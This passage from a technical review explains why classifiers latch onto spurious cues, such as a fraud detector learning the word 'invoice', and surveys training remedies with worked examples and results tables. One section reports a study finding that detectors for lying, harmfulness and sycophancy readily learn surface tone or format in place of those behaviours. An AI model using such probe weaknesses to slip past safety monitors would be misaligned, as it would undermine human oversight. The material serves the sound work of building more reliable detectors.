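Ravuru and Srivastava also used the confirmed patterns to retrain the classifiers. They grouped the training examples by label and by whether a pattern was present, then drew equally from each group. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, they retrained only BERT's final layer, a method called deep feature reweighting. Accuracy on the combination of label and identity group with the lowest accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in an earlier project that used human labels for the groups. On McCoy and colleagues'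 challenge set, a different method, which trains the classifier alongside a small model that sees only the cues, raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points to 65.0%, still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The procedure can find only patterns that fit in a short expression, so it misses most differences of topic and style. One edit often removes several cues, so the measured effect of each is an upper limit. The procedure also can't show which cues are spurious. On CivilComments, it confirmed all ten patterns it had selected, including mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation. But the largest effect came from removing words such as "idiot" and "stupid", which lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 percentage points. Insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so a good detector should react when they are removed.

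## Why training favours the cue, 2018 to 2026

Tests such as UNMASK can show that a classifier uses a cue, but not why training gave the cue so much weight. In the invoice example, the classifier learned "invoice" because the word separated the two classes better than the improper credential request did. But classifiers also learn cues that are weaker evidence than the general sign, even when the general sign would have been enough on its own. Researchers have found several reasons for this, mostly in experiments with images or artificial data, where they could control how well each feature predicted the label.

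### Chance

Some cues are coincidences. Suppose a developer has 20 labelled anomalies and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. Each token appears in 5% of all texts, independently of the others and of whether the text is an anomaly. On average, a token will appear in one of the 20 anomalies. The probability that it appears in at least five is:

1 − [sum, for k from 0 to 4, of C(20, k) × 0.05<sup>k</sup> × 0.95<sup>20−k</sup>] = 0.0026

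C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts out of 20. With 10,000 tokens, about 26 will therefore appear by chance in at least a quarter of the 20 anomalies. With 200 anomalies, a token would have to appear in at least 50 to reach the same share, and the expected number of such tokens is practically zero.

Twenty-six meaningless words are enough to mislead naive Bayes. If each appears in 25% of the training anomalies and 5% of normal texts, its presence adds 1.61 to the log-odds of an anomaly and its absence subtracts 0.24. A training anomaly contains 6.5 of the words on average, which raises its log-odds by 5.9. A new anomaly contains only 1.3 on average, the same as a normal text, which lowers its log-odds by 3.7. The test that Gardner and colleagues proposed would correctly exclude most of these words. With 1,000 normal texts, a word found in five of 20 training anomalies has a z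 of 3.8, below the threshold of about 5, which is corrected for the number of words tested. Ordinary training makes no such correction.

A random split can reveal this problem because the test anomalies don't share the coincidence, though they would share a campaign's keyword. But a developer with 20 anomalies can spare only a handful for testing, so the result will be very uncertain.

*Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) describes how unrelated variables can be strongly correlated in a dataset with many variables and few examples. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, apply this to rare classes. If a meaningless feature is present in half of all examples, the probability that all n anomalies have the same value for it is 2<sup>1−n</sup>. For ten anomalies this is 1 in 512, so about 20 out of 10,000 such features would have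 the same value in all ten. Each additional anomaly halves that number.

Normal examples can also help by showing that a feature is just as common among them. Hackstein and Bender tested this on tissue images, with a hospital as the cue. The hospital supplied 90% of the 100 images in the rare class and 10% of those in the common class. Accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of class and source, was lowest when the classes were equal in size. It rose with a moderate surplus of the common class but fell when the surplus reached 30 to 1, because severe imbalance causes its own problems. Extra normal examples also do little against a cue that is rare in normal data, such as a copyright tag.

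A large dataset doesn't rule out coincidences either, since only a few examples may contain a given pattern. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) reports that neural networks learned small patterns that researchers had added to a few of 50,000 or 60,000 training images.

### Gradient starvation

Naive Bayes sets the weight of each feature from that feature's own counts. Logistic regression and neural networks adjust all their weights together by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In logistic regression, the gradient for one example and one feature is:

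gradient = (predicted probability − label) × feature

The label is 1 for an anomaly and 0 for a normal text, and the feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A negative gradient raises the weight.

A training anomaly might contain both "invoice" and the improper request. The detector initially gives it a probability of 0.5, so the gradient is −0.5 for both features and both weights rise. The weight for "invoice" rises faster because the word appears in more of the anomalies. Once that weight has raised the probability to 0.99, the gradient for the request, which is the general sign of abnormality, is only −0.01. This is a fiftieth of its initial size, although the email has not changed.

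Anomalies that lack the cue still influence training after the detector has learned the cue. In the invented company, 80 anomalies contain the improper request, and 72 of these also contain "invoice" if the two features are independent. When every anomaly has a probability of 0.5, the total pull on the request's weight from the 80 emails is 80 × 0.5 = 40. If the detector then learns "invoice", so that the 72 emails reach 0.99 while the other eight stay at 0.5, the total falls to 72 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.5 = 4.7, and the eight exceptions supply 85% of it. If every anomaly had mentioned an invoice, the total would have fallen to 0.8. Several remedies therefore count such exceptions more heavily.

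*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. Its analysis concerns a class in which every example has one feature and only some have another, and it shows that the frequent feature slows the learning of the rarer one. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave a more general definition. Feature i starves feature j if:

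dz<sub>j</sub>* / d(s<sub>i</sub>²) < 0

Here s<sub>i</sub> is the strength of feature i, meaning how prominent it is across the training examples as the untrained network represents them. The response z<sub>j</sub>* is how much the fully trained network reacts to feature j. The inequality means that strengthening feature i while feature j stays the same makes the network less responsive to feature j. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens to the weaker of two features when training links them. The proof covers very wide networks that change little during training and use cross-entropy, the usual error measure for classifiers.

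They demonstrated the effect with two crescent-shaped groups of points. When the crescents interlocked, a network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both horizontal and vertical position. When the researchers moved the groups just far enough apart for a straight line to separate them, the network learned a nearly straight boundary that used only horizontal position and passed very close to the points. Longer training and several standard methods of preventing overfitting did not restore the curve.

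Another experiment used coloured images of handwritten digits, and a network had to tell low digits from high ones. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The network's accuracy was 91.1% in training and 23.7% in the test, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.0% in the test. This is weaker evidence of starvation than the crescents experiment, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong and a digit's shape could predict at most 75% of them. Colour predicted the training labels better, so any method that fits the data well would have used it.

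Pezeshki and colleagues compare the problem to learning chess from a book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that follows the arrows makes no errors on the book, so it gets no further signal to learn chess. They see no harm in the network learning the arrows if it also learns chess. Starvation can be useful when the test data contain the same cue, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker features that are just noise.

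### Simplicity bias

Starvation makes a small lead grow, so it matters which feature the network learns first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) argue that networks usually learn the simplest feature first. They call a feature simpler if the decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to classify as accurately as that feature allows. A feature that is high for one class and low for the other needs one piece, while a feature along which the classes alternate in five bands needs four.

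The presence of "invoice" is a simple feature in this sense. A request that doesn't fit the sender is more complex, because it depends on a combination. A bill from a supplier and a password notice from the IT department are both normal, but a password request from the supplier is suspicious, and so is a bill from the IT department. No weighted sum of "from IT" and "about a bill" can separate the suspicious emails from the normal ones. The sum would have to be above the threshold when both features are present (a bill from IT) or neither is (a password request from the supplier), and below it when only one is. This is impossible because the two suspicious sums add up to the same total as the two normal ones. The naive Bayes example avoided this problem by treating the improper request as a ready-made feature, which a neural network would have to construct for itself.

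Shah and colleagues tested how strong the bias is by joining pairs of images. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1 and the bottom half was a car or a truck, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. One of the four networks they tested told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicles. On the joined images, all four relied entirely on the digit. Shuffling the vehicles among the test images did not change their accuracy, but shuffling the digits reduced it to chance. In artificial data, networks likewise relied on one simple feature instead of 249 complex ones that predicted the label equally well.

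The bias can persist even when the simple feature predicts the labels less accurately than the complex ones. In another artificial dataset, the simple feature could predict at most 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. Networks trained on this data scored about 95% and ignored the complex features. Without the simple feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%. Networks therefore can't be using a cue only because it gives the best fit to the data.

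These datasets are far from ordinary text, and the idea that real spurious cues are simple was a hypothesis. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work relied on partly artificial data because nobody had a rigorous general definition of a feature. They supplied a definition and established the bias for networks with a single hidden layer. Another measure of simplicity is how easily a linear classifier can read a feature from the untrained network. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes a 2020 finding by Hermann and Lampinen that when two image features are equally predictive, networks typically learn the one that is easier to read in this way.

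### Geometric and statistical skews

Simplicity does not fully explain why classifiers rely on the cue, because they can do so even when a general sign is equally simple and more reliable. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) showed this in tasks where a straight boundary based on the general sign alone classifies every example correctly.

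Their explanation builds on a result by Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. When a straight boundary can separate two classes, there are usually infinitely many that do. Soudry and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained by gradient descent with the logistic error tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training example. This is the same as finding the smallest weights w that satisfy:

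minimise ‖w‖² such that label × (w · x) ≥ 1 for every training example x

In this formula the label is +1 for an anomaly and −1 for a normal text. Training approaches the widest-margin direction very slowly. After t steps, the training error has fallen roughly in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from that direction has fallen only in proportion to 1/log t.

In the simplest case, the widest-margin boundary gives the cue no weight. Suppose the general sign is +1 for every anomaly and −1 for every normal text, while the cue is +1 or −1 and usually matches the label. A weight of 1 on the sign and 0 on the cue satisfies every condition. Putting positive weight on the cue would increase the margin for examples where it matches the label but reduce it for the exceptions, so the sign would need a larger weight to compensate.

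In real data, however, general signs vary in strength. The faintest sign in a larger group of examples is likely to be fainter, and classifying that example with the same margin takes larger weights. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the necessary weights grew with the number of training images, though they did not explain why. The cue matches the label in most examples, so the faintest general signs will tend to be in that majority. Nagarajan and colleagues call the resulting difference in weights a geometric skew.

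In an invented example, a detector flags an email if its score is positive. The general sign of abnormality can be as faint as 0.2 in anomalies that contain "invoice", but it is always 1 in the few that don't. In normal emails, the sign is −0.2 in some that lack the word and −1 in the few that contain it. The cue is +1 when the word is present and −1 when it is absent. A detector that uses only the sign needs a weight of 5 to give the faintest anomalies a score of 1. The widest-margin detector has a weight of 1.67 on the sign and 0.67 on the cue, and its margin is 0.56 rather than 0.20.

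| Email | Sign | Cue | Score, sign only | Score, widest margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training anomaly with "invoice" | 0.2 | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Training anomaly without it | 1 | −1 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| New anomaly, faint sign, no "invoice" | 0.2 | −1 | 1.0 | −0.33 |
| New harmless bill | −0.2 | +1 | −1.0 | 0.33 |

Both detectors classify all the training emails correctly, but the one with the wider margin misses the new anomaly and flags the harmless bill.

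Nagarajan and colleagues proved general limits on the weight of the cue. Let r be the size of the weights the sign needs to classify the exceptions alone, divided by the size it needs for all the examples. If the cue is always +1 or −1, its weight lies between 1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1. In the invoice version r is 0.2, so the limits are 0.11 and 4. As exceptions become rarer, r shrinks and the lower limit approaches 1. When the exceptions alone need weights as large as the whole dataset does, r is 1 and the upper limit is zero.

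Gradient descent can leave some weight on the cue even without a geometric skew, because training stops long before it reaches the widest margin. Suppose again that the sign is always +1 or −1, and that the cue matches the label in a share p of the examples. All examples start with about the same error, so the first step raises the cue's weight by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 times as much as the sign's. If p is 0.9, the cue gains 80% as much weight as the sign. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew.

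Later training reduces the cue's weight relative to the sign only slowly. With exponential loss, which behaves much like logistic loss, the cue's weight settles near ½ log [p / (1 − p)], or 1.1 for p = 0.9, while the sign's weight keeps growing with the logarithm of training time. The cue has about 17% as much weight as the sign after 1,000 units of time, and still has about 8% after a million. The detector classifies all its training examples correctly, but after 1,000 units it would miss an anomaly without the cue if the sign were less than about a sixth of its usual strength.

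To isolate this effect in neural networks, the researchers made an image dataset in which the cue matched the label exactly half the time. They then duplicated the matching images until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates can't change the widest-margin boundary, yet networks trained on the duplicated data relied more on the cue. A similar imbalance could arise in email if one campaign sends hundreds of nearly identical messages.

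Linear classifiers did not rely on the cue in these simple tasks when neither skew was present. Nagarajan and colleagues expect reliance on the cue to have other causes in real tasks, such as a general sign that only partly predicts the label. General signs are usually this imperfect in anomaly detection, which makes the cue even more useful to a classifier.

### Whether the training method matters

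These biases are stronger in some forms of training than in others. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, compared standard gradient descent on small random batches of data with Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. They trained a small network on digits with a coloured patch that matched the label, then swapped the colours for the test. Accuracy was 66.6% with standard gradient descent and 86% with Adam. Adam also did better on the hardest combination of label and cue in two text datasets, MultiNLI (where the cue was negation) and CivilComments (where it was the mention of a demographic group).

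Adam does not remove the bias. On joined images of digits and vehicles, accuracy on the hardest combination was 0.8% with standard gradient descent and 14% with Adam. Pezeshki and colleagues had also tried Adam on their crescents and got the same nearly straight boundary. Developers already train most language models with Adam or a close relative, so many of the text classifiers that learned cues probably did so despite Adam's advantage over standard gradient descent.

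Batch size may also matter. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits and found that the networks learned the colour quickly and the digit only later. Smaller batches, which make each training step more random, reduced the reliance on colour, while random noise in the images increased it. Their theoretical explanation assumes that the network already contains separate parts for the cue and the general sign. The question is still open, and *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (October 2026) examines which effects of competition between features are common to different training algorithms and which depend on the algorithm.

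### Feature strength in language models

A language model has already learned to represent many properties of text before a developer fine-tunes it, and this affects which properties a detector can easily use. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) cites a 2021 finding by Lovering and colleagues that two things predict a feature's influence: how easily a classifier can extract it from the model before fine-tuning, and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contain.

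In 2026, researchers ranked 37 text features by how readily a classifier learns each one when another feature fits the labels equally well. In one comparison, every training passage in one class was Spanish text with code and every passage in the other was English prose, so a classifier could fit the labels perfectly by learning either the language or the presence of code. When the researchers then tested the classifier on Spanish prose and English text with code, it classified the passages by language.

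They could build 663 such pairs from the 37 features. Each pair allowed two contests, since they could also train on English code and Spanish prose, which made 1,326 in all. In every contest the two features always coincided in training, so neither was better evidence than the other. The researchers trained both fine-tuned classifiers and probes, mainly on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. For each contest they averaged the log-odds in favour of one feature over the two kinds of test passage, and then gave every feature a single strength score such that:

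average log-odds for feature A over feature B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The scores resemble Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. To test the scores, the researchers left out each pair in turn, recalculated the scores from the remaining pairs and predicted the winner of the omitted pair. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

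Features that change the whole passage, such as its language or the use of digits for letters ("l3375p34k"), were among the strongest. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest. So if all the lies in a training set share a tone or format, a detector will probably learn that tone or format instead of the lying. In one contest between lying and emotional tone, the "not emotional" class contained only accurate passages during training. The fine-tuned classifier still confidently put a passage of absurd falsehoods about the tides in that class.

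For probes, simple geometry explains much of the ranking. Suppose that feature A shifts a passage's average activations by +a when present and −a when absent, and that feature B shifts them by +b or −b. In training the features coincide, so the classes are centred on a + b and −a − b, and a typical probe scores a passage by its position along the direction a + b. A test passage with A but not B lies at a − b, and its score is:

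(a + b) · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

The probe therefore follows whichever feature shifts the activations further. If the shift for A has length 3 and the shift for B has length 1, the score is 8, which strongly favours A. A format that affects every word can shift the average a long way, while a false statement may barely move it. Exaggerating the losing feature, for example by making every sentence a blatant lie, moved the probe's log-odds by only 0.22 on average, although the gaps between features were commonly 5 to 20. The log-odds of fine-tuned classifiers moved by 3.7.

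Activation shifts explained much less of the ranking for fine-tuning, which gave more weight to small marks such as a single planted word. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63. Strength alone did not explain which cue a fine-tuned classifier learned either. A classifier trained to separate confident, happy passages from hesitant, sad ones learned mood. When the researchers paired confidence with sadness instead, it learned confidence, and they could not find out why.

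### Naming the intended feature

The researchers also tried telling the classifier which feature to use by adding an instruction to each training prompt, for example to classify the passage by how many specific figures it contained and ignore everything else. They compared the result with what a neutral prompt of the same form produced.

Naming a feature in the instruction usually made fine-tuned classifiers rely on it more, even when they had previously favoured a competing feature. Some of the strongest features were relied on less when named, but classifiers already used these so heavily that there was little room for an increase. Probes changed very little. A probe reads only the model's representation of the passage, which the instruction barely altered even though it changed the model's answer. A developer who knows which general sign a detector should learn can therefore name it when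 fine-tuning, but would need another method for a probe.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) reports a similar effect without further training, using prompts whose examples fit two features equally well. It found that instructions were particularly good at steering models already trained to follow instructions.

Model size made some difference. On Qwen3.6-27B, which is about 16 times as large, all the safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning. Harmfulness gained a lot, while lying and the others gained less and mostly stayed near the bottom of the ranking. Naming the intended feature also worked well for lying on this model. One reason for the difference could be that a small model may sometimes fail to recognise that a statement is false. The order of the features was much the same in four other models, with correlations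 of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

One language model wrote all the passages to order and another checked that they had the intended features, so the lies are not ones that a person or model told for a reason. Real cues also seldom match the label perfectly, and there are usually more than two. When the researchers extended the method to six features at once, fine-tuning and probes agreed less well on the ranking.

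AI systems did most of the work. People designed the experiments and wrote the report, but they did not review the code in detail. They considered the passages the greatest risk, but only spot-checked them. The lead researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, and gave the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct.

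## Attempts to train the cue out, 2019 to 2026

Once a test has exposed a cue, the developer can try to train a detector that doesn't use it. The methods differ mainly in whether the developer must already know the cue itself, which examples contradict it, or only where each example came from. Researchers have tried most of these methods on natural language inference, reviews and toxic comments rather than on rare anomalies. They compare the results with ordinary training, which minimises the average error over all examples. They usually measure worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of label and cue that the classifier handles worst.

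### Masking and editing

The simplest remedy for a known cue is to mask it by deleting the header or replacing the word with a placeholder in every text. Masking is safe for text unrelated to the label, such as the lines the server added to Linguist list messages. It fails when other cues remain, as they did after Verma deleted the most heavily weighted words from a news dataset.

Masking can also remove information the classifier needs. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) points out that a sentence may lose its meaning when a word is masked. For example, "not" is a cue for contradiction in inference datasets, but it can also be the word that makes two sentences contradict each other. Removing a cue from a network's internal representation carries the same risk. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP*, a talk by He (2022),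 describes an experiment that repeatedly removed the parts of the representation that a classifier could use to detect word overlap. This lowered accuracy on the inference task because it also removed information the task needed.

Counterfactual examples are texts that people have edited slightly to reverse the true label while keeping the cue words. The developer trains on both versions. The talk gives a toy example with two reviews, "The book is good" and "The movie is boring". Naive Bayes gives "book" a weight of +1 and "movie" −1. Adding the edited versions, "The book is not good" and "The movie is fascinating", reduces both weights to zero. But it also reduces the weight of "good" from +1 to zero, because the edit left "good" in place and the word now appears once in each class. So training on the edits preserves the weight of a general sign only if people thought to change that sign.

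Uncontrolled edits can strengthen a cue. In one set of inference examples, contradictions made up 52% of those with a negation word before editing and 66% afterwards. Among examples with over 90% word overlap, the share labelled entailment rose from 66% to 77%. More varied edits gave better accuracy on a second dataset, but adding more edited examples soon stopped helping. For the invoice company, this would mean changing the sender, the request and the payment details in different emails instead of always rewriting the same sentence.

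### Balancing the data

A developer can also add or discard examples until the cue is equally common in both classes, much as Dixon and colleagues added harmless passages containing identity words. Balancing works best when the cue is irrelevant to the label. In one test with RoBERTa, the cue was either a pair of exclamation marks or high word overlap, and researchers balanced the training examples so that it no longer predicted the label. The classifier trained on high-overlap examples still did worse on examples with low overlap, because judging those takes different evidence.

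The word "invoice" resembles word overlap more than it resembles exclamation marks. Balancing it in the training data would stop the detector from flagging every bill, but would not teach it to recognise a fake password notice. The company would still need examples of other frauds, or a detector that can recognise an improper request in an unfamiliar form.

Schwartz and Stanovsky argued more broadly against balancing, partly on the grounds that balancing every combination of words leaves nothing to learn. They also described SWAG, a test of common sense whose builders removed the examples that a model could easily solve. The first models to attempt the finished test scored 59%, but larger models soon reached 86%. HellaSWAG then used stronger filtering, and scores still rose from 47% to 93%. Schwartz and Stanovsky inferred that larger models learn increasingly subtle cues, though better understanding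 of language could also have raised the scores.

They accept that balancing removes some cues and can improve generalisation. They also make an exception for social biases, where a developer may not want the classifier to fall back on an association even if it is common in the data. They object to balancing as a way of removing every cue, so there is still a good case for correcting a cue that a developer has identified and judged harmful.

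One of their alternatives is to let a classifier abstain. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which could be praise or complaint. The classifier labeled it positive with 99.99% confidence. An email filter that abstained could pass such ambiguous cases to a person, but this example shows why a classifier's confidence may be a poor guide to when to abstain.

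### Fitting the residual of a cue-only model

He and colleagues and Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, independently proposed a method that leaves the data unchanged. The developer first trains a small model that sees only the cue, then freezes it and trains the main detector alongside it. Training minimises the error of their combined prediction:

log p(y | x) = log p<sub>cue</sub>(y | x) + log p<sub>main</sub>(y | x) − log [sum, over all labels k, of p<sub>cue</sub>(k | x) × p<sub>main</sub>(k | x)]

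The last term makes the probabilities add up to 1. During training, the cue-only model already accounts for the cue, so the main detector gains little by learning it too. After training, the developer discards the cue-only model and uses the main detector alone.

In the invoice example, 90 of the 100 emails that mention an invoice are anomalies, so the cue-only model gives them log-odds of log(90/10) = 2.20. It gives emails without the word log-odds of log(10/990) = −4.60. Subtracting these values from the original naive Bayes sums leaves 3.69 for any email with the improper credential request and −1.59 for any email without it, whether or not the email mentions an invoice. The subtraction also removes the effect of anomalies being rare, so the developer adds back the prior log-odds of −2.30.

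| Email | Original score | Score after fitting the residual |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar invoice fraud | 99.7% | 80% |
| Fake password notice | 29% | 80% |
| Harmless bill | 65% | 2% |

The company now catches both frauds and delivers the bill. It is now somewhat less confident about the familiar fraud because it ignores a word that was informative there.

The main detector also has less to learn from. When training begins, the 72 anomalies with both features already have a combined probability of 90%, so together they contribute 72 × 0.1 = 7.2 to the gradient for the request's weight. The eight anomalies that contain the request but not "invoice" have a probability of only 1%, so they contribute more than the other 72, at 8 × 0.99 = 7.9. If "invoice" predicted every label, there would be no such exceptions, the gradient would be zero and the main detector would learn nothing.

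He et al. tested the method on McCoy et al.'s challenge set, where relying on word overlap often gives the wrong answer. They used overlap as the main input to the cue-only model. On examples that contradict the cue, BERT's F1 rose from 7.8 to 70.9, from 0.4 to 41.2 and from 11.9 to 61.0 for the three types of sentence. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell from 84.5% to 81.7%. Deleting the training examples that the cue-only model got right lowered MNLI accuracy much further, to 51.7%.

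The challenge set may exaggerate both the problem and the gain. He reports that a BERT model was right on only 12.9% of the challenge examples where high overlap did not mean entailment, but on 82.5% of similar examples drawn from MNLI itself. Some of the errors on the challenge set may therefore come from its unfamiliar sentence structures.

The combined formula assumes that, within each class, the cue is independent of everything else in the text. Clark and colleagues broke this assumption by planting a token that usually indicated the label and a second token that signalled when the first was unreliable. The main detector learned to overcorrect for the cue-only model's prediction. In the test, it gave the label suggested by the cue an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased classifier would have given it 33%. Letting the detector learn how much weight to give the cue-only model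 fixed this and raised test accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%. On some other tasks, the detector learned to ignore the cue-only model. The researchers needed a penalty to prevent this, but they chose its strength using the test data, which a developer facing a new fraud could not do.

### Labelled groups

Some methods need a label for each example's group, meaning its combination of class and cue. The invoice company has four groups: 90 anomalies with the word, 10 anomalies without it, 10 normal emails with it and 990 normal emails without it. Ordinary training is dominated by the 90 and the 990. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, minimises the average error in whichever group currently has the highest:

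minimise over θ: the maximum, over groups g, of [(1/n<sub>g</sub>) × sum of loss(x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>; θ) over examples i in g]

Here θ stands for the detector's adjustable weights and n<sub>g</sub> for the number of examples in group g. During training, the method increases the importance of groups with high error.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compared Group DRO with other remedies on BERT. Group DRO raised accuracy on a challenge set for MNLI from 62.4% to 72.5%, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell by only 0.6 points. *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (Nguyen, 2022) notes that the method needs a group label for every training example and can overfit small groups. In the invoice example, a large network could memorise the ten anomalies that lack the word, reducing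 its error on them to almost zero without learning what makes them fraudulent.

Deep feature reweighting, or DFR, needs far fewer group labels. The developer trains a network in the ordinary way, then freezes everything except the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction. A new last layer is then fitted, usually by logistic regression, on a small dataset with equal numbers from every group. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) introduced the method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* and found that it worked much better when the small dataset was held out from the original training.

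*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* applied DFR to the Amazon reviews in which "book" was paired with praise and "movie" with complaints. Ordinary fine-tuning had scored 53.3% on the harder test set. Retraining the last layer on 5% of an unbiased dataset raised the score to 83.1%, and using all of it raised the score to 88.9%. DFR fails if the frozen network has not learned a usable general sign, since a new last layer can only reweight the features it receives.

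### Learning from a first model's errors

Developers often don't know the cue and have no group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed using the errors of one classifier to train another. The developer trains the first classifier briefly, so that it learns the easy patterns but not the exceptions, and collects the training examples it gets wrong. A second classifier then trains from the beginning with those examples counted λ times:

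loss = λ × (sum of losses on the first classifier's errors) + (sum of losses on all other examples)

At the invoice company, the original detector misclassifies the ten anomalies without "invoice" and the ten normal emails with it. Counting each of these emails nine times and refitting naive Bayes raises the fake password notice's score from 29% to 78% and lowers the harmless bill's from 65% to 17%. The developer never has to specify the word. But a mislabelled email would probably be among the errors too, and would also be counted nine times.

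Across two image and two text datasets, the method raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 16.2 points and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. This gain closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO. The method still needs a small validation set with group labels, which Liu and colleagues found essential for choosing λ and the length of the first training run. If the first classifier trains for too long, it may fit every example and leave no errors to learn from.

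*Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaces the cue-only model in the combined formula with a weak first classifier, which removes the need to describe the cue. But a weak classifier can pick up general signs of abnormality as well as cues, so the main detector may unlearn those signs too.

Interpolated learning, the method that Korakakis and colleagues introduced, changes the network's internal representations instead of the weights on examples. A small model first divides the training data into examples it classifies correctly, called the majority, and those it gets wrong, called the minority. Whenever the main classifier trains on a majority example, the method blends its representation with that of a random minority example from the same class:

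z = (1 − λ) × z<sub>majority</sub> + λ × z<sub>minority</sub>

The share λ is random but never exceeds one half, and the label stays the same. In the invoice company example, the representation of a fraudulent invoice would take on some features of a fraud that doesn't mention an invoice. The word "invoice" would then be a less reliable sign of fraud, while features common to both frauds would remain.

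The table shows percent accuracy on two of the text datasets in their comparison, the Founta collection of abusive tweets and CivilComments. "Minority" means test examples in groups where the cue is misleading.

| Method | Tweets, average | Tweets, minority | Comments, average | Comments, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.3 | 35.6 | 85.2 | 63.5 |
| Residual of a cue-only model | 69.5 | 53.1 | 83.8 | 69.6 |
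| Group DRO | 76.2 | 57.3 | 82.1 | 69.5 |
| Deep feature reweighting | 76.3 | 56.9 | 83.7 | 69.8 |
| Just Train Twice | 76.1 | 55.6 | 83.9 | 69.9 |
| Interpolated learning | 78.8 | 61.2 | 84.7 | 73.9 |

The older methods performed about equally well on the minority examples, although they require different information. Interpolated learning did best on both datasets and lost the least average accuracy. It also improved larger models, including one with three billion parameters. But it needs minority examples in every class, so it could not help a company whose recorded frauds all mentioned invoices.

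### Generative classifiers

Another proposal is to use a generative classifier, which requires no information about the cue. This kind of classifier models what texts in each class look like and chooses the class under which a new text is most probable. Naive Bayes is a simple example. Most modern detectors are discriminative, meaning they learn only to separate the classes. Some studies, mainly of images, had suggested that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts.

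In *Generative vs Discriminative?*, Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026) compared discriminative and generative text classifiers. They had a language model rewrite film reviews in youthful slang or Shakespearean English, with slang mostly on positive reviews. When style matched sentiment in 90% of the training reviews, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT, which is discriminative, and almost zero for a generative classifier based on GPT-2. On CivilComments, the scores were 44.8% and 32.8%, respectively.

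BERT and GPT-2 differ in design and training, so these results alone could reflect the choice of model. The researchers also compared small networks of nearly equal size on artificial data, and the generative one again relied more on the cue. Their explanation is that a generative classifier has to model everything typical of a class, including its style, while a discriminative one can ignore whatever doesn't help tell the classes apart. Some hybrids did better, including a GPT-2 model trained to write the label after the text instead of the text after the label. At one size it reached 54.0% on CivilComments, compared with 42.2% for a BERT model of similar size.

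### Training on several sources

If the training data come from several mailboxes or websites, the developer can look for signs that work equally well in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, attempts this by seeking a representation for which the same classifier is the best one in every source. The exact problem is too hard to solve, so developers use an approximation:

minimise over Φ: the sum, over sources e, of [R<sub>e</sub>(Φ) + λ × (dR<sub>e</sub>(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

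Φ is the detector's raw score, R<sub>e</sub> is its average error in source e, and w multiplies all the scores. If a cue is more reliable in one mailbox than in another, larger scores would reduce the error in the first and smaller scores would reduce it in the second. The derivative is then not zero, and the penalty λ discourages use of that cue. A sign that is equally reliable everywhere incurs no such penalty.

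Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the method works regardless of which of three mechanisms links a cue to the label. The label can produce the cue, as when a gang puts the same phrase in all its emails. A hidden factor can affect both; for example, the end of a tax year might bring both more bills and more fraud. The way people select examples can also link the two, as keyword searches did for abusive tweets.

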